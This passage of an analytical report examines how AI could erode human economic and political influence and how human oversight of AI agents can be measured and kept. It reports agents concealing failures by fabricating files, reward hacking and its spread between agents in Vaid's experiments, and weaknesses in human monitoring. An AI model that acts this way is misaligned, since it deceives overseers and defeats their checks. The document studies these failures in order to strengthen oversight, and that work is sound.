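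This leads to different views of a state-funded basic income. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would fund one generously while competing with other countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if governments did fund one, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer needed their taxes. Drago and Laine are also more hopeful about remedies, and want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

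### What oil revenue does to governments

Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a test of whether governments serve people because they need them. A government funded mainly by oil sales needs fewer taxpayers. Political scientists call countries with such governments rentier states.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals showed the same pattern, but exporters of other commodities didn't. He found at least limited support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and hand out favours, it pays for security forces, and it produces growth without the social changes that usually favour democracy. However, a comparison between countries can't easily rule out that oil countries differ in some other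 way, or that dictatorships depend on oil because they have ruined their other industries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time between 1800 and 2006. They found no systematic resource curse, and judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries producing at least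 $500 of oil per person count as oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that oil states were becoming more democratic, but other countries were doing so faster. Lall, who handled missing data differently, also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after nationalization.

The best evidence comes from countries where the oil began to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries for up to ten years before and 20 years after production peaked. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend, and about 13 points above it in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years, and pro-democracy protests became more common. Because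 the exact year of a peak is hard to predict, rulers probably hadn't changed course in anticipation of it. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since a ruler might lose power because he can no longer pay his soldiers rather than because he has started to need taxpayers.

Oil doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources, about $8,000 per person a year. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who report that Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while the figure in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

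There are problems with applying this evidence to AI. Most of it concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, while many of the leading AI companies are in the United States. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and remained one. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

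Who gets the money also matters. Oil did little visible harm to democracy when foreign companies kept the profits. If AI companies keep most of their profits, governments will still need other taxpayers, though the companies may have too much influence over governments. The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police officers and officials, and AI could eventually replace them too.

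### Fear and usefulness in the history of the vote

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that states gave people more say because they needed taxes and military service from them. Another explanation is that ruling groups extended the vote because they feared a revolution. In a 2000 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a promise to share wealth wouldn't have been enough, because rulers could break it once the threat of revolution had passed, whereas the vote gave people lasting power to enforce it.

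Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) tested whether the threat of revolution led countries to extend the vote, using data on Europe from 1820 to 1938. They measured the threat by revolutions in neighbouring countries, which a country's own reforms are unlikely to have caused, and found that these revolutions made an extension of the vote more likely. But revolutions also spread ideas, so this design can't separate fear from persuasion. Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) compared places within England and found that those close to the farm riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. This comparison is cleaner, but it covers a single reform, which still left most men without a vote.

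The evidence that people won the vote by being useful is mostly that voting rights expanded during wars. Britain gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, during the First World War, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War. But wars change many things at once, and Prussia conscripted men for about a century, yet rich taxpayers had far more voting power than poor ones in elections to its own parliament. Public education is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to states' need for capable citizens, but one study they cite, by Agustina Paglayan, traces many school systems to rulers' wish to teach obedience after violent unrest.

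If people won the vote because governments feared them, they could lose their jobs and still keep their influence, as long as they can still threaten a government. The greatest danger to that influence would then be automated surveillance and policing. Drago and Laine draw a parallel with the ancient world, where bronze was scarce and small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Power spread more widely only when cheap iron made it possible to arm large numbers of men. AI weapons could likewise concentrate power if only a few governments can afford good ones, or spread it if cheap drones are enough to resist an army.

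### Rights that don't depend on work

Pensioners produce little for the market, yet in rich democracies they vote more than young people do, receive large payments from the state and keep their property. A politician who cuts pensions loses votes whether or not the recipients work. The law also protects the property of shareholders who have never had a job. Supporting everyone could also take a much smaller share of total income. If AI tripled output per person, a third of that output would equal everything produced per person today.

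Pensioners keep their rights without working, but the state still needs the workers who pay for their pensions and expect to receive one later. The example therefore shows only that part of a population can keep its rights without working. No country has tested this with its whole population. The closest cases are small Gulf monarchies such as Qatar, where oil and gas revenue supports the citizens and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. The citizens live well and have little political influence, but they never had full democratic rights to lose. Norway has kept its democracy, but it gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and still depends on its taxpayers.

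Property may protect people's comfort better than their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge points out that English landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting out far richer. Suppose a family's savings grow by 3% a year while total wealth grows by 20%. After 20 years the family is 80% richer, but its share of total wealth has fallen by 95%. A family that owned a broad mix of the fast-growing companies would avoid this, so the example is partly an argument for spreading ownership early.

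Votes are harder to dismiss because they count equally whatever the voters earn. A government that wants to ignore votes has to rig elections or make votes matter less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the latter. Politicians might rely on AI systems to propose and write laws that few people understand, while companies use their growing wealth to influence both politicians and voters. This is possible, but the last of the five steps has the least support, because none of the evidence from oil states or the history of the vote shows an established democracy taking rights away from people because it no longer needed their work.

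### Scarce human tasks and slow institutions

Another reply is that the tasks people keep may become more valuable, as they do when people and machines are complements. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens as automation approaches 100%. In simplified form:

labour income ≈ (1 − β) × G

Here β measures how much of production is automated, and G combines everything else that affects workers' total pay, including the amount of capital and AI labour. If the share of production that still needs people falls from 10% to 1% while G grows twentyfold, labour income doubles. But the formula applies when AI does nearly all the work, so labour's share of total income still approaches zero. Workers could therefore be much richer than today and still have very little economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed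 to absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities.

Rising wages wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. In one simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before full automation. In another, some tasks can never be automated, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Nobody knows yet which tasks, if any, will remain impossible to automate.

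A third reply is that society changes slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see institutions as a source of stability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where safety matters. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi doubt that even artificial general intelligence would make a bureaucracy without people possible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technical progress.

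Slow change gives people time to respond, but competition still pushes in the same direction. Slow change may also make a response harder to organize if there is never a clear crisis. Slow institutions can even speed up the replacement of people. Employers who hire a person have to pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules, and Kulveit and colleagues note that few comparable rules apply to AI. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reforms rather than claiming that institutions will cope unaided, and they criticize people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake. Their reply gives good reason to doubt that people will lose their influence within a few years, but not to doubt that they could lose it over several decades.

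### Two kinds of dependence

The withdrawal tests in earlier sections measure how much AI systems depend on people, whereas the argument about influence concerns how much the economy and the state depend on human labour. Either kind of dependence can fall without the other falling.

Waymo's 3,000 cars share about 70 remote assistants. If each car replaced one taxi driver, 3,000 drivers would lose their work and the bargaining power that came with it. The system would still depend on the assistants, who might have considerable bargaining power. A test that locked out the assistants could find a large withdrawal effect, but it would not measure how much influence the drivers had lost.

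A model can also become less dependent on people while the rest of the economy needs their labour as much as before. If a developer replaces all its paid graders with AI feedback, its model depends less on people, but hospitals still need as many nurses. Dependence on labour falls only when somebody uses the model to do work that people used to do.

People can also keep their jobs but lose influence over the results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. Suppose a bank's loan officers approve whatever the software recommends, and the bank grows because its decisions are fast. Employment figures would look healthy even though the officers' judgement of who deserves a loan no longer mattered.

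### Early signs

Several figures could give a warning, though each can change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

| Sign | Recent value | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 53.8% in US businesses outside farming in late 2025, the lowest since 1947 | Most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT |
| Companies' share of tax revenue | 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022 | It covers all companies, not just those that profit from AI |
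| Household spending | About 70% of US GDP | Rich households can keep the total high |
| People in the armed forces | About 1.3 million on active duty in the US, down from 3.5 million in 1968 | Conscription ended and weapons changed long before modern AI |
| Important decisions made by AI | No published figure | People may approve decisions without considering them |

The labour share published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had already fallen from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, so AI can't have caused most of the decline. Kulveit and colleagues use a broader measure, which stayed at around 60% for over a century. They propose adding AI's share of GDP as a separate category, which would help to distinguish AI's effects from older causes.

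Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They contrast the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with Norway, which gets 30% from oil, and Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, although some of the income tax falls on investments rather than wages. A high share from companies doesn't prove that people have lost influence. Ireland is still a healthy democracy, though corporation tax made up nearly 30% of its tax revenue in 2024, even without a one-off payment from Apple, and ten companies paid more than half of that tax. It would be more worrying if the share of revenue from AI companies rose while spending on education fell and elections weakened.

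For the armed forces and the police, the number of people who could stop an order matters more than the total number of staff. Suppose an order to fire on protesters has to pass through ten officers, any of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The order gets through 11% of the time. If software that never refuses takes over eight of the ten roles, the order gets through 64% of the time, even if the army keeps its headcount the same by moving the eight officers to other jobs.

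## Keeping oversight when performance no longer requires it

The army officers in that example can refuse an order only because the army needs them to carry it out. Similarly, many people are able to oversee an AI system because it needs their help. Oversight here means being able to notice what a system is doing wrong and to stop or change it. When an agent moving a dental practice's records needs the receptionist to explain the dates, she is already at the screen and may notice that it is about to delete a patient's file, so the practice pays nothing extra for her oversight. Once the agent can read the dates by itself, she will do other work unless the practice pays her to watch or a rule requires it.

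The practice may have good reasons not to pay for oversight. Suppose the agent needs no help, but in one job in 1,000 it sends records to the wrong people, which costs the practice $50,000. If the receptionist would stop half of these failures by watching, she would save the practice an average of $25 a job, but the three hours of her time would cost it $60. If each failure also does $150,000 of harm to patients, her watching is worth an average of $100 a job to the practice and patients combined, but still only $25 to the practice. The practice will then stop overseeing the agent unless somebody outside insists on it.

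A withdrawal test covering 100 jobs has a 90% chance of including no such failure, so the results will usually be the same with or without the receptionist.

A system can also need people who can't oversee it well. A developer may depend on a grader who compares two finished programs but can't see that the agent deleted a customer's backup while writing one of them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal a failure, for example by fabricating a file. If a model learns to please its graders, their ratings may even reward concealment.

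| Person | Does the result need them? | What they can notice | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist who answers an agent's questions | Yes | Wrong entries, while she is at the screen | Changes the agent hasn't made yet |
| Grader who sees only final answers | Yes, for the next model | Faults visible in the answer | Nothing the agent has already done |
| Auditor who watches a live log of payments | No | Suspicious payments | Payments that haven't gone out |

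### How experienced users supervise agents

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use found that experienced users do this more often and also interrupt the agent more often.

| Measure | Lower experience or complexity | Higher experience or complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
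| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The last row comes from customers who use Anthropic's models in their own software. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message.

One explanation is that people oversee agents less as they come to trust them. Involvement is lowest on complex tasks, where errors may be hardest to see. The 67% figure is an upper limit, because the model that classified the tool calls sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved. The rise in interruptions may only mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks. If about a third of these users' interruptions supply context or a correction, as in the study's overall sample, they do so in only about 3% of turns.

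Anthropic is inclined to think that experienced users focus their oversight better. A new user who approves every step rarely has to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Approving every step may never have involved much scrutiny. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That rate could come from careful users of a good agent or from people who click "yes" without reading, a habit that Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

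These figures can't settle the matter because they don't measure errors. If 10 of 100 turns contain an error worth stopping, a user who interrupts nine turns may have caught nine of the errors or none. The study also mostly covers software, which people can test before they use it. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approving each step may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

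The agent's questions are another safeguard. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

Companies could also require approval only for the actions that matter most, those that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so this would remove over 99% of the requests users read when they have to approve every action. Users would still have to read about 8,000 requests per million actions, and the software would have to recognize irreversible actions in advance.

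### More code than people can read

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers spend the same number of hours reviewing code, they can either review one eighth of it as carefully as they used to review all of it, or read everything and spend an eighth of the time on each line.

However, engineers who no longer write code have more time to review it. Someone who used to write for five hours and review for one could review for six, which would be enough to cover three quarters of the eightfold volume of code. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity rather than quality, but reviewers have to read every line whether or not it is useful.

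When engineers wrote code themselves, they also scrutinized each line as they wrote it, though nobody counted this as review. Anthropic found that Claude Code users leave most decisions about how to carry out the work to the agent, so an engineer who requests a change may not see most of its details until review.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has a Claude model check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Because the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, the test shows that automated review can add to their work, but not how well it would work without them.

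Suppose there are 100 serious bugs, of which human reviewers catch 80 and miss 20. Adding an automated reviewer that catches a third of the missed bugs leaves about 13. If the company then drops human review, the automated reviewer has to catch 92% of the 80 bugs that people used to catch just to keep the number missed at 20. The company can't tell from its incident records whether it would, because they contain only bugs that people missed. It would have to test the automated reviewer on bugs that people caught.

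An error that gets through can also spread to other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

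Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop agents that saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

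Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Still, the results are a good reason to check agents' work before it enters a shared record, and to hide rejected work from other agents. A reviewer who reads a sample of the code at the end of the week may find an error only after dozens of agents have copied it.

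### Whether overseers lose their skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper, which has no new experiments, builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, even though they still have to take over in the rare cases that demand the most skill.

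The paper also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains on it, so the next model writes summaries that are even easier to approve. Hearts and thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable chatbots in a similar way, but here the training would weaken the check on an agent's actions. The paper includes no measurement of whether this has happened.

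The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after (summarized in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

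Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for differences between the patients. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so that difference should have raised the detection rate.

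Other differences could still explain the fall, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period. Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that seasonal variation or a longer trend could have contributed, and treats the result as an early signal.

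A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
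|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before the software was introduced. For all 13 doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.95 times the starting odds, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.11. The Polish figure, 0.69, is well below that range.

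However, the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors still had the software on some days, so they may have come to rely on it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. Together, the evidence doesn't establish that experienced doctors lose skill within months.

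This evidence may have little bearing on people who hand over the whole task, because these doctors still performed every examination themselves. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". How fast such people lose the ability to judge code is unknown, and the loss may take years to show.

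Results achieved with AI can't show the loss either. Across 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. A hospital that looked only at examinations with the software would see good results even if its doctors were getting worse. To find out whether they were, it would have to switch the software off from time to time.

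### Measuring oversight with planted errors

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one shouldn't. Overreliance is a behavior rather than a level of trust, so a questionnaire can't measure it. A tester needs cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

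Mitchell and colleagues list some indirect warning signs. Reviewers may spend less time on each decision while approving just as often, disagree with the agent less and less, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But reviewers of an improving agent might also work faster and disagree less. Planted errors, which the paper calls canaries, give more direct evidence:

1. Collect errors that have done harm or nearly did, and rank them by severity. Include some that leave the final result looking right, such as a deleted backup.
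2. Insert them at random into the agent's work, with a block that keeps the harmful action from taking effect. Tell the overseers that such tests take place, but not when.
3. For each error, record whether the overseer noticed it, how long that took, and whether their attempt to stop the action would have worked.
4. Record how often they stop work that contains no planted or real error. Someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.
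5. Give the same errors to any automated reviewer by itself, and to people and the reviewer together.
6. Repeat the test at different hours of a shift and every few months.

The main result is the share of errors that people stopped:

share stopped = share noticed × share of those noticed in time × share of those the person could stop

Suppose the tester plants 100 errors. The overseers notice 60 of them, 42 of those before the harm would have occurred, and stop 36. They therefore stop 36% of the planted errors (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.86), with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 46%. Measuring the three factors separately also shows what to repair. Better training or shorter shifts might help with the 40 errors that nobody noticed, faster alerts with the 18 that people noticed too late, and a working stop button with the six that people noticed in time but did not stop.

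Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones remain:

total real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors noticed

If the overseers found 12 real errors in the same work, the estimated total is 12 / 0.60, or 20, so they missed about eight. This assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones. If real errors are harder to notice, the overseers missed more than eight.

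Planted errors have to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. At one planted error per 500 actions, planting 100 errors takes 50,000 actions, so a small company would have to combine results from many overseers or several months. If an overseer accepts a planted error, the tester should remove it from shared records immediately, because Vaid's findings suggest that other agents may copy it if they can see it.

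Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge individual employees. Staff who fear this may learn to recognize the usual planted errors and neglect everything else. Reporting results only for teams and changing the errors often would reduce the risk. The paper suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

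It also proposes ways to improve oversight, such as having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's, practise the task without AI, or leave approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it. A company could test which of these work by planting errors. It might find, for example, that two-hour shifts raise the share of planted errors stopped from 36% to 50%, while longer explanations from the agent make no difference.

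### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the outputs, stay alert to their tendency to rely on the system too much, and intervene or override it.

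The requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that amendments adopted in May postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. One reason was that the technical standards were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought the EU time.

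Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts obligations on the models rather than on the people around them. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft has opened it to public consultation, so the final version may differ.

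The table compares these rules with the simplest one, which is to require a person to approve every action.

| Rule | Would somebody notice a planted error? | Could they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Not if they approve without reading | Yes, before the action |
| Article 14 | They must be able to, but the article sets no minimum share | Yes, if they notice in time |
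| Ban on hidden reasoning and resisting shutdown | Only if somebody is reading the reasoning | Yes, if they notice in time and the model obeys |

A company could follow any of these rules and still fail the test. Article 14 comes closest to passing because it covers noticing, stopping, and the risk that people will trust the system too much. But a trained employee with a clear screen and a stop button might still miss two thirds of the planted errors. Microsoft's rules would make an overseer's work easier but wouldn't provide an overseer. The two approaches complement each other because oversight requires both a person who is watching and a model that doesn't work around the stop button.

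Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The argument is sound, although Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions. Testing supervisors with planted errors would measure their ability to monitor and intervene, and a rule requiring such tests would leave companies free to choose how people supervise.

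The EU still has time to require companies to measure how well human oversight works. Companies whose high-risk systems meet the AI Act's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the matching requirements, so the standards will largely determine what Article 14, on human oversight, means in practice. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. A standard for oversight could require companies to report the share of severe planted errors that people stopped, and to have an independent tester choose the errors so that companies can't plant only easy ones. That standard still wouldn't cover most coding agents or other systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

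Such a standard would also have to specify whether an automated reviewer may work alone. If it stops 90% of planted errors and people stop 36%, requiring human review alone would make the system less safe. But testers can plant only the kinds of error they think of, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors the agent does. A sensible rule would let automated reviewers do most of the reviewing, but require people to keep the power to stop the system and to check closely a random sample small enough to read properly.
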